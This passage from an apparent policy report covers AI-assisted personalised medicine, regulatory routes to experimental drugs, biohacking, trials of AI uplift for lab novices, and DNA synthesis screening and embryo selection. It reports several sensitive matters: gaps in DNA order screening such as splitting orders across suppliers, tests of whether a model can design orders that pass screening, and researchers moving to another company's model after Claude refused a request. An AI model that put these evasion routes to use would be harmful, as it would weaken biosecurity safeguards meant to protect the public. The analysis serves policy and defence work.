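Conyngham had much less money, and AI did more of the specialist work in his case. His dog, Rosie, had mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs, and surgery and chemotherapy had failed. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and directed him to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). He had a background in machine learning but none in biology. He paid the centre about $3,000 to sequence Rosie's DNA and offered to analyse the results himself.

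He first planned to use an existing drug. He used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, to model a faulty protein that drives this cancer, and found a drug that might act on it. The manufacturer refused to supply it for a dog, according to the health magazine POZ (2026).

Conyngham then designed a vaccine. Roberts's *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer* reports that he used ChatGPT to identify mutated proteins the immune system might recognise, and AlphaFold to predict their structures. POZ adds that he used Grok, another chatbot, for the final design. Martin Smith, a computational biologist at UNSW, advised him on the analysis. Pall Thordarson's laboratory at the same university turned the design into mRNA, packed it in tiny fat particles and had the vaccine ready within two months. The laboratory had made hundreds of mRNA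 molecules before, but never a cancer vaccine. Conyngham has pointed out that the chatbots did not collect the samples, sequence the DNA, or make or inject the vaccine.

He also needed an ethics committee's approval before anyone could inject the vaccine, and he found the paperwork harder than creating it. The founder of a canine cancer charity told Rachel Allavena about him. Allavena, a veterinary scientist at the University of Queensland, already had approval to test immunotherapy in dogs, which solved the problem. Rosie had her first injection in December 2025, after a ten-hour drive. Contacts mattered here too, but Conyngham made them along the way. The scientists gave their time because the project interested them, and without such help the vaccine would have cost far more. POZ cites an estimate of $100,000 per person for a human version.

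Rosie's largest tumour shrank by about half, and she was soon chasing rabbits again, but another large tumour did not respond. Rosie had also received a checkpoint inhibitor, and Thordarson said it was difficult to tell which treatment had done more. Egan Peltan, a biochemist and company founder, thought the checkpoint inhibitor alone was the simplest explanation.

Steven Lin, a cancer doctor at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, suggested that Rosie's vaccine might have helped even if the AI had chosen the wrong mutations. He and his colleagues had found that ordinary COVID mRNA vaccines can make tumours more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. Lin thought a personalised vaccine might still work better and wanted a larger study.

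Rosie died in August 2026. Conyngham said he had not been able to get the next vaccine made in time, according to 新智元's *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), a Chinese news report. That month he launched Gamgee, a company to make personalised vaccines for other dogs, with $4 million from investors led by Founders Fund. Gamgee was already running clinical trials in Australia, according to PYMNTS's *One Dog’s Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026).

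Rosie's case couldn't show whether the vaccine itself helped, but a trial with a comparison group can. Merck and Moderna tested a personalised mRNA vaccine in 157 people with advanced melanoma. All of them received a checkpoint inhibitor, and some also received the vaccine. After five years, the risk of relapse or death was 49% lower in the vaccine group, and the checkpoint inhibitor can't explain the difference because both groups took it. Personalised cancer vaccines are therefore promising whatever happened to Rosie, but the best evidence for them comes from companies and hospitals that could enrol and follow many patients.

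### The exception open to every patient

The FDA's single-patient route is part of a programme called expanded access, which lets seriously ill people take unapproved drugs outside a trial. Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Expanded Access* (2026) sets out the conditions. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative, the possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the drug's development. The process has four steps:

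1. The patient's doctor asks the drug's manufacturer to supply it.
2. If the company agrees, it gives the doctor a letter for the FDA.
3. An ethics board reviews the plan. With a waiver, its chair or one other member can do this alone.
4. The FDA reviews the application. Treatment can begin after 30 days, or sooner if the agency agrees.

In an emergency, the FDA can give permission over the telephone, and the doctor sends in the paperwork afterwards.

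The FDA approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests (99%) in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). That is about 3,600 requests a year, three times the rate of 2010 to 2015. In that earlier period, the agency took a median of four days to handle non-emergency requests. Sijbrandij's request took two days, which was quick, but he had little advantage over other applicants at the FDA itself.

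Approval may be somewhat less certain for the kind of personalised treatment he has been developing. In one set of figures from the FDA's *CBER Expanded Access Submission Receipt Reports*, the agency's centre for biological products, which regulates vaccines and cell therapies, allowed 173 of 192 non-emergency requests (90%) and all 136 emergency requests.

These rates leave out everyone whose request never reached the FDA. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, says companies are far more likely to refuse than the agency is, and no law obliges them to supply a drug. Sijbrandij had an advantage at this earlier stage because he could search the world for candidate drugs and was the largest investor in the company that made the first one. AI could help other patients with the search, but it can't make a company agree to supply a drug. It could also fill in the application, but paperwork is rarely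 what stops people, since the simplified form takes a doctor only about 45 minutes.

Some patients have used publicity, rather than AI or a fortune, to seek privileged access to experimental treatment. In 2019 Jaci Hermstad, a 25-year-old from Iowa, was dying of a rare form of the nerve disease ALS and wanted a drug that nobody had yet tested in humans. Her family circulated petitions, appealed to President Trump on Twitter and enlisted members of Congress. The FDA then gave an early sign that she would get the drug, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Ethical 'quagmire'* (2019) reports.

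People with inside knowledge of medicine still have to meet its approval requirements. In testimony published by the New Hampshire General Court, a Mayo Clinic employee describes trying to arrange an experimental transplant of gut bacteria for a man with tumours in his neck. A willing donor was available, and a specialist at the clinic agreed to do the transplant, but only after the clinic's ethics board and the FDA had both approved it.

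The results of expanded access are hard to judge because the FDA's figures count applications, not patients who recovered. One patient can account for several applications, as Sijbrandij did. The drug is not always free, because the FDA can let the company charge for it.

### Right-to-try laws

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 comes closer to a legal bypass because it doesn't require the FDA's permission. Patients with a life-threatening disease may take an unapproved drug if they have run out of approved treatments, can't join a trial, and have the agreement of their doctor and the manufacturer. Forty-one states had already passed similar laws.

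Few people seem to have used the federal right-to-try law. Companies supplied 12 drugs under it between 2018 and 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, according to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*. Nobody knows how many patients took them, because the FDA has to publish only the number of drugs. The White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for Trump's claim that the law saved thousands of lives. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% right to try.

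Manufacturers have little reason to avoid the FDA when they will later need its approval to sell the same drug. The agency may also know of dangers from confidential trial data that a patient's doctor has never seen, which is why Johnson & Johnson requires FDA oversight. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute still supports the idea of a right to try but concedes that the law failed. He and some of the law's critics agree that it had one indirect benefit, making more people aware of expanded access.

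The law removed the need for the regulator's approval, but patients still needed the manufacturer's consent, and few obtained drugs this way. This suggests that the regulator was not the main obstacle to getting a drug that only one company makes. The main obstacle may be different for a treatment that a patient can commission from scratch, as Conyngham did, because no single company controls the supply.

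Doctors have learned little from the outcomes of patients who took drugs under right to try. The FDA did not use these clinical outcomes for any of the 21 drugs when deciding whether to approve them for sale. If these patients had taken the same risk in a trial, their results might have helped later patients.

### Treatment abroad and outside the rules

The other legal way around a national regulator is to travel abroad for treatment. This is harder to measure than expanded access because no single agency tracks all the patients who leave. As Sijbrandij's trips to Germany and Beijing show, someone has to find the right clinic, which AI can make much easier, and the patient has to be well enough to fly. A hospital at home may also have to continue the treatment, as surgeons did when they removed Sijbrandij's shrunken tumour.

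Some places also have looser rules. Montana passed a law in 2025 that lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have completed only the first stage of human testing, though the clinics still have to find a willing supplier. In Australia, researchers can start many trials after notifying the regulator, without waiting for its approval. Sijbrandij argues that this system is just as safe and wants the United States to copy it. But Conyngham's trouble with his application, admittedly for a dog, shows that Australian ethics committees can still take a long time.

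William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, went much further than either man. Upworthy Science's *Is Red Tape Depriving Patients of Life-Altering Therapies?* reports that he gave an experimental herpes vaccine to 20 people, on a Caribbean island and in hotel rooms near his campus, without approval from the FDA or an ethics board. One of them said that his outbreaks stopped within a year. Halford's scientific training and a supply of vaccine let him bypass FDA and ethics review, which left the 20 people with no independent reviewer to protect them if something went wrong.

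## Biology done outside regulated laboratories

Few people start with Halford's training and supplies. Biological work requires knowledge, a design, materials, and skilled people with the right equipment. AI has made knowledge and designs much easier to obtain, but it has so far done much less to replace skilled people and laboratories.

### The four inputs

| Input | What has become cheaper or easier | Main controls in the United States |
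|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Getting answers that once required a specialist | Safeguards that AI developers choose to build |
| Design | Predicting how proteins and genomes will behave | The same safeguards, which don't cover open-source tools |
| Materials | Reading DNA, and making longer pieces of it | Screening of DNA orders, and FDA rules on products meant for people or animals |
| Skilled hands and equipment | Little so far | Safety rules set by funders, employers and shared laboratories |

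Access to knowledge has changed most. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems that could be solved at a computer to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. With AI models from 2025, these novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts without it, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not using them to full effect.

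Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Developers build those safeguards voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out in September 2026 that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks. Strict safeguards can also block dual-use knowledge that medicine needs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom.

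Design means deciding what to make, such as which protein fragments a vaccine should carry. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models whole genomes. These tools let researchers test a few promising candidates instead of many poor ones. But predictions are uncertain until tested in a laboratory, so the tools save some experiments without removing the need for them.

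Among materials, DNA has changed most. Sijbrandij's figure of about $500 for a whole genome is the price of reading DNA, which tells a patient about a tumour but doesn't produce any DNA. Controls therefore concentrate on synthesis, or making DNA to order. Scientists have done this for decades, but they can now make much longer sequences and assemble them into genes, or even the complete genome of a virus, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal Science. Laboratories usually ordered DNA from specialist companies, but some can now make it themselves with a benchtop machine.

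### Who already works outside institutions

"Biohacking" is a loose term for biology done outside scientific institutions, often by people without formal training. *Finding a Regulatory Balance for Genetic Biohacking*, by Guerrini, Sherkow and Zettler, draws on interviews with 38 people who lead, take part in or study such work. Some biohackers make algae glow, while others inject themselves with genetic material, hoping to grow more muscle or treat HIV. Many believe they have a right to do science and to decide what happens to their own bodies, and that established institutions have failed the public.

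Nobody knows how many biohackers there are. The main online group had over 5,000 members in early 2020, while a 2017 estimate put the number of enthusiasts and followers in the United States at 30,000, many of whom may never have done an experiment. Working entirely alone seems to be unusual, since only 8% of biohackers in a 2013 survey said they experimented exclusively at home.

Many biohackers use community laboratories, shared workshops open to the public. Members usually sign a safety agreement and take a class or pass a test, and the laboratory can expel them for breaking the rules. Biohackers also depend on each other for materials and advice, which makes secrecy harder. Outside these laboratories, few rules apply, even voluntary ones.

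Some biohackers hear from patients who have run out of treatment options. One told interviewers that it was heartbreaking to turn away people with genetic diseases who asked for a cure. These requests suggest that demand for treatment outside conventional medicine already exceeded what amateurs could supply well before AI models could help with a design.

### How US law reaches them

Guerrini and colleagues describe the law as it stood in about 2020. The FDA has the broadest powers, and its authority over a product depends largely on the use the seller intends. If a website offers a gene-editing kit to treat an illness or build muscle, the kit is arguably a drug, even if the supplier gives it away. The FDA can act if the kit or any of its components crosses a state or national border. If the seller intends a similar kit only for altering bacteria, the FDA has no authority over it.

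The FDA also has no authority over experiments, including self-experiments, with materials that nobody supplied for use in people or animals. It doesn't control information unconnected to a seller either, such as one group's instructions for making an adrenaline injector at home. If the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's general advice, the FDA has the least control over the input that AI has made easiest to get.

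Even where the FDA has authority, it may not learn about work that someone does privately and never discusses. It also often chooses not to enforce its rules when the risk to the public is small.

States can fill some of the gaps. In 2019, California passed a law requiring sellers of gene therapy kits to warn customers that the kits are "not for self-administration". The state also investigated Josiah Zayner, a biohacker who sold gene-editing kits, for practising medicine without a licence, but it closed the case later that year. Experimenting only on oneself probably doesn't count as practising medicine.

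Private law can also discourage unsafe work. Suppliers have a reason to be careful because an injured customer might sue them. Patent owners can forbid dangerous uses of their technology if they find out about those uses and are willing to pay for a lawsuit. Guerrini and colleagues conclude that officials should try to enforce existing law better before asking for new powers.

Several federal research rules apply only to federally funded work. A university scientist who wants a government grant has to accept them, but someone with enough money to equip and run a private laboratory can avoid them.

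### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI can replace laboratory training comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours' training in using AI. A randomly chosen 77 could then use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

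The participants then worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

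The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people did, and AI made no significant difference.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants with full attendance records | 79.7% | 62.5% |

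The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but only the cell culture result came close to statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

AI seems to have helped people get started and make partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group got that far. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

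The models were most useful for step-by-step instructions, such as how to look after cells. They were poor at helping with DNA assembly, often giving wrong sequences or recommending the wrong materials. The AI group and the internet group both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

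The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that AI made no difference.

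In other ways the trial was easier than what someone working alone would face. It provided an equipped laboratory, and participants didn't have to buy materials, set anything up or combine the tasks into a single project.

### How far the trial applies to newer models

The models in the trial are more than a year old, and open-weight models have since matched them, so people can get that level of help without a developer's supervision.

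Newer models can answer more biology questions correctly, but that alone may not change the result. By mid-2025, the best model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, yet the novices in the trial still struggled. Zhang and colleagues found large benefits with models of the same generation, which suggests that the results differed because of the laboratory work and not because of the information the models could provide.

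The finding about faulty DNA designs is probably the most out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model analyses biological data and designs proteins better than earlier models. The findings about technique should last longer, unless AI begins to control laboratory equipment or guide people visually as they work. People have also had another year of practice with AI. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the size of the benefit today is unknown.

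Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

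The CB-1 rating doesn't necessarily conflict with the trial, even though the participants had roughly the background that CB-1 describes. Anthropic says it can't be sure the model passes the threshold and treats it as if it does as a precaution. The rating also concerns a much newer model. A company deciding on safeguards before a release can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to announce a discovery.

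In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. In September, it based its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on the model's weaknesses: it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that this conclusion depends heavily on tests run by people, which are slow and involve few participants.

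Anthropic nevertheless restricted some advanced biology on both models, apparently because it considered being near the threshold reason enough. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies should make this practice explicit by adding warning levels based on which obstacles a model has reduced. These levels would also give outsiders more information, because "below CB-2" could describe a model that removes none of an expert team's difficulties or nearly all of them.

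### What AI adds for someone who can hire experts

A trial with novices gives little evidence of what AI would let a wealthy person do, since a wealthy person doesn't need to learn to grow cells. They can hire someone who has done it for ten years, or pay a contract laboratory to run the experiments. For them, how much AI helps experts matters more than how much it helps novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that the same is true for catastrophic risk, because experts will reach dangerous abilities first.

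AI seems to help experts plan. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, plans by biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though none was fully workable. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". All this evidence concerns planning, and no published trial appears to have tested experienced biologists with AI in a real laboratory.

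AI may also reduce the need for particular specialists. In an exercise for Anthropic, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to establish much, and they only had to write a plan.

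AI might help a rich person avoid colleagues who would object to a dangerous or unethical project. Anyone who hires experts for such a project has to tell them something about it, and any of them could refuse, resign or report it. A contract laboratory can also turn down a client. If AI does more of the planning, fewer people need to understand the whole project. If AI lets generalists do a specialist's job, the employer also has more candidates and is more likely to find one who won't object.

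But the employer still needs people to do the lab work, and they can see at least part of what they are making. CB-2 comes close to measuring whether a project still needs the person whose objection would matter most, because it depends on whether a team could succeed without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. In September, Anthropic concluded that a team could not.

Colleagues who object also help people with good intentions, because they notice mistakes. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1's plans were optimistic and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures for doses and yields were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users with relevant expertise caught more of these errors. A rich man who replaced his scientific advisers with a model could inject himself with the wrong dose.

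A model can also refuse a request, but its user can try another one. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. One group had links to a military research institute. When Claude refused, the group sent its request to a different company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered.

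These were trained scientists, several with institutional or state backing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the biological cases did not involve its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, warned against treating the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme, since scientists study the same viruses to protect people from them. Some of the researchers hid their locations, but they may simply have wanted a better research tool than their country could offer.

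### Screening DNA orders

Screening is the main control on materials. Companies that make DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. This was voluntary in the United States until 5 November 2026, when the government published a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must carry out both checks. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

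Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to make misuse harder. But as 王 reports, Esvelt and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also see large gaps:

- The policy doesn't cover people who pay for their own research.
- It requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA. Esvelt worries that someone could divide an order among several suppliers.
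- It covers new benchtop machines but not those that laboratories already own.
- It applies only in the United States.
- Scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence.

The first gap matters most for a wealthy individual. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen every customer, since they need to build the system for federally funded ones anyway. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should require suppliers to screen every customer, and says that the legal text already exists.

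The geographical gap may shrink without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to sell to American customers, and notes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures.

Enforcement is uncertain too. The policy gives most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Endy doubts that the agency will get enough money. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its authors write for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for Hong and colleagues' trial. Even if suppliers met that goal, up to a fifth might not screen properly, so the plan also depends on keeping a bad actor from finding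 out which ones.

AI could weaken screening as well. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA orders that would pass a supplier's checks and still produce a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts the results show whether a design would work in reality.

### Whether the physical bottlenecks are holding

Almost everyone accepts that laboratories, materials and trained people still limit what someone can do outside an institution, but they disagree about how long that will last. The Belfer Center judges that these bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". It points to suppliers that don't screen orders, buyers who divide their orders, insiders who misuse their access, and open-source models outside any company's control. It also argues that AI can replace some of the practical knowledge that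 used to take decades to acquire.

Hong and colleagues' results count against that last claim, at least for novices and mid-2025 models. Nearly all their participants failed to complete the core tasks, despite having the laboratory, the materials and eight weeks of access to unfiltered AI. The Belfer Center's argument about materials is stronger, because it depends on gaps in the rules rather than on what AI can do. Those gaps existed before current models, and the November policy closes only some of them.

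A large increase in novices' abilities might raise the overall danger less than one would expect. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Even a doubling would be serious if the outbreak could become a pandemic.

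The bottlenecks don't restrain everyone equally. An amateur lacks technique, which AI has so far done little to supply. A wealthy person can pay for technique and equipment, and can avoid some of the rules that bind a university because they don't need federal money. They still have to find suppliers who will sell to them and skilled people who will do the work. That may not be very hard for a treatment meant only for themselves, but making a dangerous virus would mean trusting several people to keep quiet about a serious crime.

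## Whether purchased biological advantages become common

Most treatments that a rich person can buy affect only that person. But if parents choose or alter an embryo's genes, their child may pass those genes on, so an early lead for the rich could outlast the first buyers. Several companies sell embryo screening, which helps parents choose among the embryos they have. No company yet offers heritable gene editing, which would change an embryo's DNA.

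### How embryo screening works

Screening requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory and grows the embryos for several days. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a company reads their DNA. Some diseases, such as Tay-Sachs, come from faults in a single gene, which the company can look for directly. Height, intelligence and the risk of most common diseases depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. For these, the company calculates a polygenic score:

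score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Each x is the number of copies of one variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2). Each β is that variant's estimated effect, which researchers work out by comparing the DNA of many adults. The parents use the scores to decide which embryo to transfer to the womb.

Some companies now screen IVF embryos for prospective parents. Orchid Health estimates only health risks, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye colour and left-handedness. Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo. Screening can cost as much as $50,000, on top of IVF, which often costs around $20,000 in the United States. By May 2026, the companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens or possibly hundreds of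 babies had been born from screened embryos.

AI plays a small part in embryo screening. The scores come from statistical analysis of genetic databases, and parents don't need a frontier model to use them. Screening is therefore better evidence of how purchased advantages spread than of what AI adds to them. AI may matter more for gene editing. Genetic Literacy Project's *Dystopian future* notes that researchers use it to design better versions of CRISPR, the main editing tool.

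### The gain from choosing an embryo

The benefit of screening is the expected difference between the embryo with the best score and one picked at random:

gain = k × σ × √(R² ÷ 2)

The standard deviation of IQ in the population, σ, is 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves it because siblings vary genetically only half as much as the whole population. k depends on the number of embryos and is about 1.54 for ten.

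In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated this choice for 100,000 families. He set R² at 14%, which he considers the maximum for this kind of score. With ten embryos, the formula gives 1.54 × 15 × √0.07, or about 6 IQ points, which matches his simulation's result. The best score he found at the time explained only 4.9% of the variance, which reduces the gain to 3.6 points.

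| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 4.9% | Gain if it explains 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 IQ points | 3.4 IQ points |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.4 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, so doubling the gain from ten embryos would take about 1,000. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) gave an earlier estimate of about 2.5 points, close to the table's figure for five embryos and the weaker score.

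Herasight's newer score may do better. Scott Alexander, in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, puts its value at 6 to 9 points, and the top of that range exceeds Gusev's ceiling. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure intelligence. Short tests contain random error, which makes any genetic score look less predictive, and correcting for that error raises the estimate.

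Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 310 rounds of IVF at a Chinese hospital, all for couples testing for serious inherited diseases. These couples had relatively good prospects, but only 55% of the rounds produced three or more usable embryos. When the researchers simulated choosing embryos by a breast cancer risk score instead of by appearance, the chosen embryo's risk ranking improved by 10 to 12 percentile points. They did not show that this would prevent any cancers, and they warn that the scores work less well for people of some ancestries.

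Chance can also make the actual gain very different from the expected one. Among 28 real families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

Results of embryo screening for disease can sound more impressive than they are. Gusev describes screening ten embryos for obesity, which he defines as a body mass index above 40. Choosing the best embryo lowers the expected index by only about one point but cuts the risk of obesity by nearly 45%, because many people who would have been just above the cutoff end up just below it. A person whose index falls from 41 to 40 still has almost the same health problems. The reduction in risk means more for a disease such as cancer, which someone either has or doesn't.

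Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence doesn't support the scores' accuracy, safety or clinical value. She also worries that parents who choose a trait might unknowingly choose a disease that the test missed. The companies reply that they have carefully validated their estimates.

### The state of heritable editing

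Screening can only pick from the variants that the parents already have, whereas editing could introduce new ones. Correcting one faulty gene might take a single change, but raising intelligence would take many. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away", as SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports. He works for a company that sells the alternative, but the start-ups pursuing editing have also had trouble:

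- Bootstrap Bio wanted to go beyond preventing disease and make people's lives better. It stopped operating in late 2025, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of the technology.
- Manhattan Genomics launched in 2025 and closed by March 2026 after its founders fell out.
- Preventive, founded in 2025, has raised about $30 million. Its early investors include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*. It says it is still doing preclinical research.
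- Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026 to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. By September it was testing its method on cells in New York, as Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports.

In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that academic scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

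Using a gene-edited embryo to start a pregnancy is illegal in much of the world. In the United States, the FDA cannot review a proposed trial, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*. The only publicly known births from edited embryos came from the work of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced them in 2018. He served three years in prison for "illegal medical practices", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

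Some companies have looked at moving to countries with looser rules. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, and an investor flew Bootstrap Bio's founder to Honduras, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Origin Genomics says it will operate only in the United States, with oversight from an independent ethics board. There is no public evidence that any of these companies has started treating patients abroad.

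### Whether the price will fall

The usual reply to fears of a genetic elite is that new technologies start out expensive and become cheap. In *What potent consumer technologies have long remained inaccessible?*, TsviBT (2026) expects this to take perhaps a decade or two for reproductive genetics, as it did for cars, computers and phones. Rich people would benefit first, but everyone else would eventually benefit more in total.

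TsviBT then looks for exceptions, meaning useful technologies that many people want and that someone could make affordable, but that have mainly benefited the rich for decades. A price of $50,000 clearly counts as expensive, but $5,000 probably doesn't, since many people buy cars that cost more. The survey excludes new products, yachts, and anything that is costly mainly because its materials are rare. TsviBT and readers still came up with several candidates, which suggest different reasons for a high price.

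| What keeps the price high | Example | Does it apply to embryos? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Private tutoring, IVF | Yes for IVF, much less for the DNA analysis |
| Regulation | Treatment available only in a distant country | Yes for editing, and for screening in some countries |
| A small market | Pet cloning, still $50,000 to $100,000 after about 20 years | Yes at present |
| Scarcity created by the seller | The Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data service | Possibly for IQ scores |
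| Status | Luxury cars, which the survey excludes | Unclear |

The list is a collection of suggestions, so it can't show how often technologies stay expensive. But IVF is an awkward exception for the optimists, because embryo screening and editing both depend on it. Live Science (2026) points out that nearly half a century after the first IVF birth, the procedure still costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, doesn't cover it.

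Some of that price is specific to the United States. In the comments on *The practical guide to superbabies*, a guide for prospective parents, one patient reports that a clinic in the Czech city of Brno charges about €3,300 for IVF. The clinic does fewer scans and blood tests than American patients usually get. If other clinics could safely do the same, the price could fall substantially without any new technology.

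The DNA analysis should be easier to make cheap. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* describes a way to reconstruct an embryo's genome by combining the parents' genomes with data from a test that IVF clinics already do routinely. Calculating another genetic score from the same data costs almost nothing.

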